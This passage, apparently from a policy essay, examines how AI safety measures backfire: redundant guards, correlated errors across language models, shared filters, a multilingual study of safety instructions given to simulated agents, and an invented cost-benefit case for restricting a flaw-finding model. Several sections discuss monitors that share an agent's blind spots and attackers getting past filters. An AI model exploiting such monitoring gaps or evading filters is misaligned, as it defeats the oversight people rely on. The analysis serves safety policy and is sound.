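The political scientist Scott Sagan applied these ideas to guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards, but Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding them could make the sites less secure. One of the new guards might be working for terrorists, which is a common-mode failure if that person can disable the whole force. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to do the work, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

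In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much the result depends on the assumed drop in effectiveness. The table compares Sagan's assumption with two alternatives, in which each additional guard reduces each guard's effectiveness by 15 or 5 percent of its current level.

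| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15 percent each time | Lose 5 percent each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought the first column implausible, since many sites employ large numbers of guards and the people who run them evidently don't expect a sixth guard to make the force useless. Extra guards can also make each other more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand its ground. A traitor who could be disastrous among five guards might also make little difference among 20. Nobody had measured these effects, but Bunn suggested doing so with the mock attacks that nuclear sites already carry out.

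A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports part of Sagan's case. Common-mode error made adding guards backfire, and shirking made its effect worse. Taking more risks did not cause a backfire by itself but left the system more vulnerable to common-mode error. For AI, this suggests that shared flaws deserve more attention than the number of safeguards.

### Organisations that seem to avoid accidents

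Researchers who studied organisations with dangerous jobs and good safety records responded to Perrow's pessimism. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examined flight operations on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck under great pressure. These researchers credit such organisations with giving safety the same priority as performance, learning from near misses, and using backups extensively. People check each other's work and can step in when somebody makes a mistake.

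Dulac and colleagues doubt that this answers Perrow. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing, and air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct an error before it causes a collision. These systems are loosely coupled, so Perrow's theory would not predict frequent disasters in them. Their operators also understand nearly everything about the technology they use. A chapter of *Organizing for Reliability* also concedes that the units in the original research were not necessarily representative of the larger organisations they belonged to.

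But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was wrong to treat accidents as inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering solution, adding backups, when removing a hazard or simplifying the design is often cheaper and safer. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink.

Developers still don't fully understand how their models work, so advanced AI looks more like the space shuttle than an aircraft carrier, and good teamwork is unlikely to be enough. Loose coupling should still help. For example, if an AI agent has to wait before making a large payment, somebody has time to stop it even if every filter has missed the problem.

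### Why everyone might choose the same system

Each company may have a good reason to choose the safeguard that everybody else uses, even if they would all be better off with a mixture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied this problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own judgement.

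Suppose two employers each hire one person from a large pool that includes one outstanding applicant, and chance decides who picks first. Each employer's own judgement identifies that applicant 70 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time. When the algorithm's first choice is wrong, its second choice is right 30 percent of the time. The table shows an employer's approximate chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

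| | Rival uses own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses own judgement | 45.5% | 42% |
| Employer uses the algorithm | 52% | 43% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each employer whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant then falls from 45.5 to 43 percent, and the chance that either of them does falls from 91 to 86 percent. An employer judging independently often notices someone the first employer missed, but one using the same algorithm tends to repeat the first employer's mistake.

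The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that this may be typical. It calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This result is less reassuring for safeguards than for hiring. One employer's mistake rarely makes another's more harmful, but safeguard failures that happen together can do far more harm than the same number of separate ones.

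### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Using models from different developers may not be enough to avoid monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. The tendency was stronger for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and for more accurate models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

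Shared errors can make a vote among models much less reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. When 15 models voted, the majority was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right 99.6 percent of the time.

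Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always move together. Averaging three equally good forecasts with that correlation reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were unrelated. The paper gives a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

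Models may also agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading or the official answer is wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a way to allow for this. Each model answered every question five times. The paper compares how often two models gave the same wrong answer with how often this would be expected, given their error rates and how often other models' wrong answers matched on the same question. Agreement above that level suggests that the two models share a weakness.

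These studies tested knowledge and forecasting, so they don't show how often different developers' safeguards miss the same attack. They apply more directly when one AI model checks another's work. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1 percent of its tasks. A monitor that misses 5 percent of these mistakes lets one through in every 2,000 tasks. If the monitor has blind spots similar to the agent's and misses half of the mistakes, it lets one through in every 200 tasks.

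### One safety instruction in sixteen languages

A shared safeguard can also fail because people use it in conditions where nobody has tested it. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (March 2026), the psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui reported a possible example, which he called "alignment backfire". He simulated groups of ten AI agents living in a residential facility under an authority figure. Over 15 turns, the scenario put them under growing pressure to accept coercion, including sexual coercion, and to exclude anyone who resisted.

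Fukui instructed none, two, five, eight or all ten agents in a group to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. The first study had 150 runs with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, half in English and half in Japanese. A "collective pathology" index rose when agents used more sexual language or wrote more private thoughts, and fell when they used more protective language.

In English, the index was much lower when all ten agents had the instruction than when none did. In Japanese, it was higher. Later runs tested two other models, with these differences in standard deviations:

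| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

Only the two Llama results and GPT-4o-mini's English result were statistically significant. The reversal in Japanese was therefore significant only in Llama, and Fukui had not registered the study in advance.

Fukui also ran 1,174 simulations with Llama in 16 languages. The instruction lowered the index in eight of them, including English, Russian and Turkish. The index rose in the other eight, including Dutch, French and Chinese, but the average effect across that group was not significant. Fukui then tried to correct the problem in Japanese by telling agents to address each other by name. The agents used names far more often, but about 86 percent of their protective remarks were still vague appeals to group harmony, and the index did not improve.

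The index is a doubtful measure of harm. The split between the two groups of languages came entirely from how often agents wrote private thoughts, which could as easily be a sign of reluctance as of trouble. Measured by refusals, the instruction helped Japanese-speaking agents near the end of the scenario, when the authority figure enforced silence. They refused 74 percent of the time if all had the instruction and 52 percent if none did.

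The instruction was also always in English, so the Japanese result might reflect a mismatch between languages. An AI model translated the other materials without review by native speakers, and the computer counted keywords instead of analyzing the meaning of the agents' words. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, the instruction did not reliably increase protective language, so its effect on those models is unclear.

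The study is weak evidence that safety instructions cause harm, but it is a good reason to test them in every language people will use. If hundreds of products copied one instruction that worked only in English, they could all fail the same users.

### Common standards or a mixture?

A common standard lets everyone learn from each failure. Downer argues that long experience with similar designs has contributed more to airliners' safety record than calculations about backups have. Regulators require new aircraft to closely resemble earlier ones, whose failures they know in detail. Ten AI developers with the same safeguard could pool their experience in much the same way, and a single correction could fix all ten systems.

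A mixture of safeguards is most useful when one system can take over from another. If several AI systems run hospitals or process payments, it is worth paying extra to make sure they don't all stop at once. A mixture is much less useful when a single breach can cause the harm. If any of ten AI systems could help someone build the same weapon, an attacker needs to get past only one filter. In the opening example, an attacker gets past at least one filter 9.6 percent of the time when the filters are separate, and gets past the shared filter 0.5 percent of the time.

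Buying from several companies may also add less variety than it seems to. In a market with few suppliers, ten products may run on two or three underlying models, and even unrelated models make many of the same mistakes.

Developers can combine the two approaches by adding their own filter behind a shared one. If the shared filter misses 0.5 percent of attacks and the second misses 1 percent of those, one attack in 20,000 gets through. If the second filter has similar weaknesses and misses half of the attacks that pass the first, one in 400 gets through, which is still half as many as with the shared filter alone. However, a developer that trusts the shared filter may neglect its own, which is the kind of shirking Sagan warned about.

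Most of the internet relies on a few encryption methods, which has the advantage that cryptographers have spent decades looking for flaws in them. But it also means that the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could affect many organisations at once. Those organisations can switch to newer standards based on different mathematics because cryptographers had developed them before the announcement. AI developers could prepare in the same way by keeping a second, different safeguard tested and ready to use.

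## How can AI regulators anticipate second-order effects?

Nobody can foresee every response to a safety measure, but many are predictable because somebody gains from them. For example, a parent who would have to buy an extra airline ticket has an obvious reason to drive instead. The six steps below build on risk-risk analysis, which compares total expected harm with and without a measure.

1. Name the target risk, and estimate how much the measure would reduce it if nobody changed their behaviour.
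2. List everyone who is likely to respond, and what each would gain.
3. Estimate the countervailing risk that these responses create.
4. Calculate the offset at which the measure stops being worthwhile.
5. Change the design to weaken the most harmful responses.
6. Choose indicators to watch and set a date for review.

The answer to the fourth step is usually below 100 percent, because a measure also has costs. If *B* is the expected benefit before anyone responds and *C* is the cost, the break-even offset is:

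1 − C/B

### An invented case: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has built a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to repair their systems, and criminals to break into them. A regulator is considering limiting access to 200 vetted organisations for 90 days. Without the limit, the developer will release the model to everyone at once.

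The target risk is a major cyberattack that relies on the model and causes $10 billion in losses. With an immediate release, the chance of such an attack over the next year is 20 percent. With the limit, it would be 5 percent if nobody changed their behaviour, because the vetted organisations would have time to repair the worst flaws in widely used software. The expected benefit of the limit is therefore 15 percent of $10 billion, or $1.5 billion.

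Three groups have a reason to respond.

| Who responds | What they gain | What happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers | Help from another model | 40% switch to a model half as useful to them | $300 million |
| Organisations without access | They save money by postponing security checks until they get the model | Their chance of a $3 billion attack rises from 4% to 10% | $180 million |
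| Vetted organisations | They save staff time by trusting the model's reports | Their chance of missing a $6 billion flaw rises from 2% to 3% | $60 million |

The responses cause $540 million of expected harm, offsetting 36 percent of the limit's benefit. The limit also costs ordinary programmers $300 million because they have to wait 90 days for a useful tool, so it would break even at an offset of 80 percent. On these figures, the limit is worth having, with a net gain of $660 million.

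The break-even figure also helps the regulator decide which estimates to improve. Even if every attacker switched to the weaker model, the offset would be only 66 percent, so the exact share that switches hardly matters. The quality of the other model matters much more, because if it were just as useful to attackers, the limit would stop being worthwhile once 64 percent of them switched. It is also much easier to test alternative models than to find out how many attackers would switch.

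The regulator then looks for a better design. A public agency could use the model to check software for hospitals, water companies and others outside the vetted group. This would cost $30 million, and their risk would rise by two percentage points instead of six. The regulator could also apply the same 90-day limit to comparable models from other developers. That would halve the share of attackers who switch, but cost those developers' customers $100 million.

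| Millions of dollars | Original limit | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit before anyone responds | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Harm from attackers switching | 300 | 150 |
| Harm to organisations without access | 180 | 60 |
| Harm from fewer checks by vetted staff | 60 | 60 |
| Cost | 300 | 430 |
| Net gain | 660 | 800 |
| Offset | 36% | 18% |
| Break-even offset | 80% | 71% |

The last step is to check the predictions. The regulator needs indicators that change faster than the number of major attacks, because major attacks are too rare for counting them to help much. Even if the chance of a major attack is 20 percent a year, the chance of one in any 90-day period is only about 5 percent, so 90 days without one is almost no evidence that the limit worked.

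| Indicator | Expected | Early review if |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best unrestricted model on a test of finding flaws, compared with the limited model | 50% | Above 80% |
| Rise in attack-related requests that other developers block | 20% | Above 50% |
| Typical time to repair a serious flaw at organisations without access | 30 days | Above 45 days |
| Share of the model's reports that vetted staff check themselves | 90% | Below 75% |
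| Vetted organisations that let an outsider use the model | 0 | 1 or more |

The regulator should set these thresholds before the limit begins, when nobody has a bad result to justify. It could review the evidence on day 60 and let the limit expire on day 90 unless it publishes reasons to extend it. The Federal Reserve's 1999 facilities also had a closing date and a price that discouraged casual use.

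A real regulator's figures would be much less certain, so it should repeat the calculation with pessimistic ones. For example, if the limit reduced the chance of a major attack only from 20 to 12 percent, the benefit before counting responses to the limit would be $800 million. Even if the harm from switching shrank in proportion, the revised limit would gain only $170 million.

### A remedy for each route

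Each of the five ways a safeguard can create a new risk has its own remedy, but a remedy for one can make another worse.

| Route | Remedy | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Cover all close substitutes equally | Small developers may be unable to afford the rule |
| Concentration | Give independent organisations access | More people can leak or misuse the model |
| Moral hazard | Protect only companies that take care | Companies may do just enough to qualify |
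| Common-mode failure | Use safeguards that work in different ways | Some of them will be weaker than the best one |
| Riskier behaviour | Keep checking how people behave | People may be more careful while someone is watching |

The goals of even coverage and open competition conflict most directly. Exempting developers with low revenue protects small companies but leaves a gap if one of them builds a model as capable as the restricted ones. Exempting weak models instead would avoid this gap, since an attacker gains little by switching to a poor substitute. A small company with a strong model would still bear the cost, and might need public help with testing.

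Giving more outside organisations independent access to a model increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with ten organisations and about 22 percent with 50. A developer can reduce this risk by hosting the model on its own computers, where outsiders can use it but can't copy it. Outsiders would then depend on the developer for access, so a regulator might want a guarantee that the developer can't cut off a critic.

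Conditional safe harbours are the standard remedy for moral hazard. They work best when the condition is closely tied to the harm. For example, the condition could be stopping a realistic attack designed by an outside tester, which is harder to fake than a safety report.

Using different safeguards on different systems makes sense when the main danger is that all the systems stop at once. If a single breach is enough to cause the harm, layering different filters on each model is safer.

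To detect riskier behaviour, the regulator could plant known flaws in test software and count how many staff at the vetted organisations find when the model misses them. A falling count would give the regulator a warning before any real attack. The staff shouldn't know which software contains the planted flaws, or they may check it more carefully than usual.

### What present rules require

US federal agencies use a guide called Circular A-4 to analyse the effects of new rules. The White House budget office rewrote it in November 2023, but an executive order in the Federal Register (2025) instructed the office to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 one.

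Under the 2003 version, agencies should consider a rule's important countervailing risks as well as its incidental benefits. The circular's example of a countervailing risk is that a fuel-economy standard could make light trucks less safe. If an agency can't put a value on an important effect, it can calculate how large the effect would have to be to change the decision, which is the same idea as the break-even offset.

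The change of version still matters for AI because some side effects take years to appear. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version used a default discount rate of 2 percent a year, which values a $1 billion harm in 20 years at $673 million today. The 2003 version uses rates of 3 and 7 percent, which value the same harm at $554 million or $258 million. A rule that prevented attacks now but slowly concentrated AI capability would therefore look better under the 2003 version. That version also focuses on effects on people in the United States and counts effects abroad separately, so an analyst could easily give too little weight to a danger that moves overseas.

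The same executive order could have its own side effect. An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, unless the new rule is exempt, as national security rules are. An AI safety rule that isn't exempt could therefore lead to people losing the protection of ten older rules, and regulators should include that loss in the comparison. Removing a precaution deserves the same analysis as adding one, but according to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the public will generally lack detailed analysis of the risks from the administration's deregulation.

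Better guidance would solve only part of the problem. In *Guidance Is Not Enough*, Robinson is also concerned about the barriers that keep agencies from following best practice, whatever the guidance says. Circular A-4 covers rules that agencies issue, not the voluntary agreements and bills in Congress that make up much of American AI policy in 2026.

The review clause in the European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on parts of the law by August 2028, on the whole law by August 2029, and on enforcement by August 2031. The 2028 report must cover regulators' resources, fines, technical standards, and how many companies have entered the market, including how many small and medium-sized ones.

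Counting new companies could give an early sign of concentration, though it won't show how many would have entered without the law. The clause doesn't specifically require the Commission to check whether a restricted activity has moved elsewhere or whether users have become careless, though the Commission could choose to investigate both.

The timing is a bigger weakness. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for another, but did not change the review dates. The first report is due on 2 August 2028, when the rules will have applied to the first group for eight months and will start applying to the second that day, so most responses will have barely begun.

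Lawmakers can act before a scheduled review, as they did with the omnibus. They acted partly because late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also extended some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones, so that growing companies would not suddenly face the rules for large enterprises. This change is sensible because a sharp cutoff gives companies a reason to stay small.

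The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has shorter review intervals. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, reports that the EU's AI Office will review the code at least every two years. Developers that sign the code must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think one is no longer adequate, according to *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys.

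The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) links regular updates to "improving and emerging model capabilities". But a framework can also become inadequate while the models stay the same, for instance if customers stop checking a system's work or attackers move to a rival. The AI Office could list such changes as reasons for early reassessment.

In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) similarly criticizes the AI Act for relying mainly on the companies that provide AI systems to monitor them after deployment, and for concentrating that monitoring on technical compliance and serious incidents. Terren points out that a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors can fall into the same risk class as a small recruitment platform with little capacity to oversee the AI it buys. The platform's staff may be much more likely to trust the system too much, and a provider that tests only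 the system would not notice.

Developers' frameworks contain a few relevant checks. OpenAI has promised that before it loosens its safeguards because of a careless rival, it will check that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. A similar check would be useful when a developer *adds* a safeguard. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves structural risks for other work, and a regulator can't assume that another company or agency has taken them on.

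### What 76 experts were asked

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of large AI models could take. The experts rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination.

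The experts generally expected most of the measures to be effective. Depending on the kind of risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The figures were 70 to 86 percent for risk assessments before release and 62 to 87 percent for outside audits.

The questionnaire did not ask about side effects. It did define risk reduction as a fall in *total* systemic risk, so a careful respondent could have subtracted any harm that a measure caused. But the experts rated four kinds of risk separately, and concentration of capability was not among them. Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and supervised by a competent regulator. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully consider costs or broader implications, and they warn against treating agreement that a measure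 works as support for adopting it.

Some experts raised side effects anyway when explaining their ratings.

| Measure | Side effect that experts mentioned | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting risky capabilities | Development could move underground | Displacement |
| Risk assessments before training | Large firms with compliance budgets could gain an advantage | Concentration |
| Releasing models in stages | People could feel falsely reassured if the early stages missed a major risk | Riskier behaviour |
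| Registering large training runs in advance | Developers could start racing if the information became public | Riskier behaviour |

Programmes that reward people for finding weaknesses in AI models could also teach them how to get around the safeguards. This concern doesn't fit any of the five routes, so the list is a starting point for the second step of the procedure. A regulator should also ask people who know the industry what else might happen.

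These comments can't show how likely or serious the side effects are, since some came from a single expert. Industry experts might have known most about how companies would respond, but they made up only 8 percent of respondents, though they were 17 percent of those invited. A future survey could fill much of this gap by asking one more question about each measure: which other risk would it raise, and by roughly how much?

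### Does the analysis take too long?

The risk a measure is meant to reduce may grow while a regulator studies the measure's side effects. Opponents can also use a duty to analyse those effects to delay the measure, because there is always another possible response to investigate.

The value of more study depends on how likely it is to change the decision. Suppose the developer in the invented case holds back its model while the regulator studies the original limit, and programmers lose $100 million a month as a result. If the study has a 10 percent chance of showing that the limit is a mistake, and dropping the limit would save $400 million, the study is worth $40 million. A study longer than about 12 days would cost more than that. If rival models are catching up, defenders also lose some of their head start, so the study should be even shorter.

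This argument justifies limiting the analysis but not skipping it. A small team could make a first pass through the six steps in a few days. It could stop once no plausible estimate would change the decision, and study the remaining questions while the measure is in force. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 similarly says that an agency may consider delaying a decision to learn more but should weigh the benefits of waiting against the costs.

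If an emergency forces a regulator to act within hours, it could adopt the measure with a short expiry date and do the analysis before deciding whether to renew it. Temporary measures can become permanent because nobody wants the blame for ending them. Requiring the regulator to publish its estimate of the offset before each renewal would make that harder.

### Can anyone know whether a measure helps?

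A more radical objection is that the future is too unpredictable for anyone to tell whether most safety measures do more good than harm. The forum post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* lists reasons to think so. Bad regulation could raise the risk of war between great powers. Centralising power reduces the risk of misuse but raises the risk of authoritarian rule. Technical safety research can speed up AI, and concern about safety contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

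The post quotes Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work, who thinks the odds that such work turns out well are worse than 51 to 49 but is still excited to do it. The post gives a more optimistic, tentative estimate of 60 percent that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but says this view could easily change.

Odds like these aren't enough to judge a measure, because the size of the effects matters too. If a measure has a 60 percent chance of preventing 100 units of harm and a 40 percent chance of causing 100, it prevents a net 20 units on average. If it could cause 200 units instead, it causes a net 20 on average. The forum post lists many ways that safety work could do harm but doesn't estimate how much each would do.

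The objection is also much weaker for narrow measures than for AI safety as a whole. It is hard to see how sending a software update to 1 percent of computers first would make a great-power war more likely. For any imagined chain of events leading to war, there is probably an equally plausible one that makes war less likely. Doing nothing carries remote possibilities like these too, so they don't favour either choice without evidence that they point mainly in one direction.

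A regulator can also avoid relying on a single measure. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt recommends a portfolio of diverse, uncorrelated approaches and continual experiments to learn which ones work. Suppose each of 25 measures has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm. If their results are independent, the chance that more of them help than harm is about 85 percent. The benefit disappears if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as that slower development is always safer.

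Kolt also wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to worst-case outcomes. In the invented case, this would strengthen the argument for limiting access, because a major cyberattack is the largest loss. But the analysis must also give more weight to the worst outcomes a measure could cause. If a proposal would leave one company or government in control of the most capable AI, its worst outcome might be as bad as the disaster it is meant to prevent. The objection is strong for such proposals, and a regulator should be reluctant to adopt one it couldn't undo.

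### When a reversible trial is possible

A trial lets a regulator stop a harmful measure early. Suppose a 90-day limit has an 80 percent chance of gaining $900 million and a 20 percent chance of losing $600 million, which gives an expected gain of $600 million. If the regulator could recognise a failure and stop after 30 days, when a third of the loss ($200 million) had occurred, the expected gain would rise to $680 million.

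Limited access suits this approach because a developer can widen access at any time, while narrowing it is much harder. If a developer restricts a model that everyone could use, attackers still know the flaws they found with it, and they still have the model itself if the developer published it. A regulator who is unsure which option is better therefore has a reason to start with limited access.

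The effects also have to appear quickly and often enough to measure, so trials are better at measuring changes in behaviour than the disasters those changes might cause. Suppose a regulator randomly gives some organisations access to the model and wants to know whether those without it suffer more breaches. If a serious breach hits 4 percent of one group and 6 percent of the other in a year, the trial would need about 1,900 organisations in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 90 to 80 percent in the share of reports that staff check would take only about 200 in each group.

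Even a well-run trial can give misleading results if people know it will soon end. A company may wait out a 90-day limit but move its work to another developer if the limit looks permanent. The regulator could allow for this by asking companies what they would do under a permanent rule, or by checking whether they sign long-term contracts with other developers.

Regulators can't test some measures in a trial. A treaty or a limit that covers every frontier developer has no comparison group, and a safeguard against a very rare disaster could go decades without a real test. Other measures set off responses that continue after the measures end. For instance, if American export controls led China to build a large chip industry of its own, the factories would still be there after the controls were lifted.

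A regulator can still test parts of these measures separately. It can run mock attacks on a safeguard, try an audit procedure at a few companies, or study how firms responded to a similar rule in another industry. It can also build in a way out, such as an expiry date or a limit that loosens automatically if other countries fail to join.
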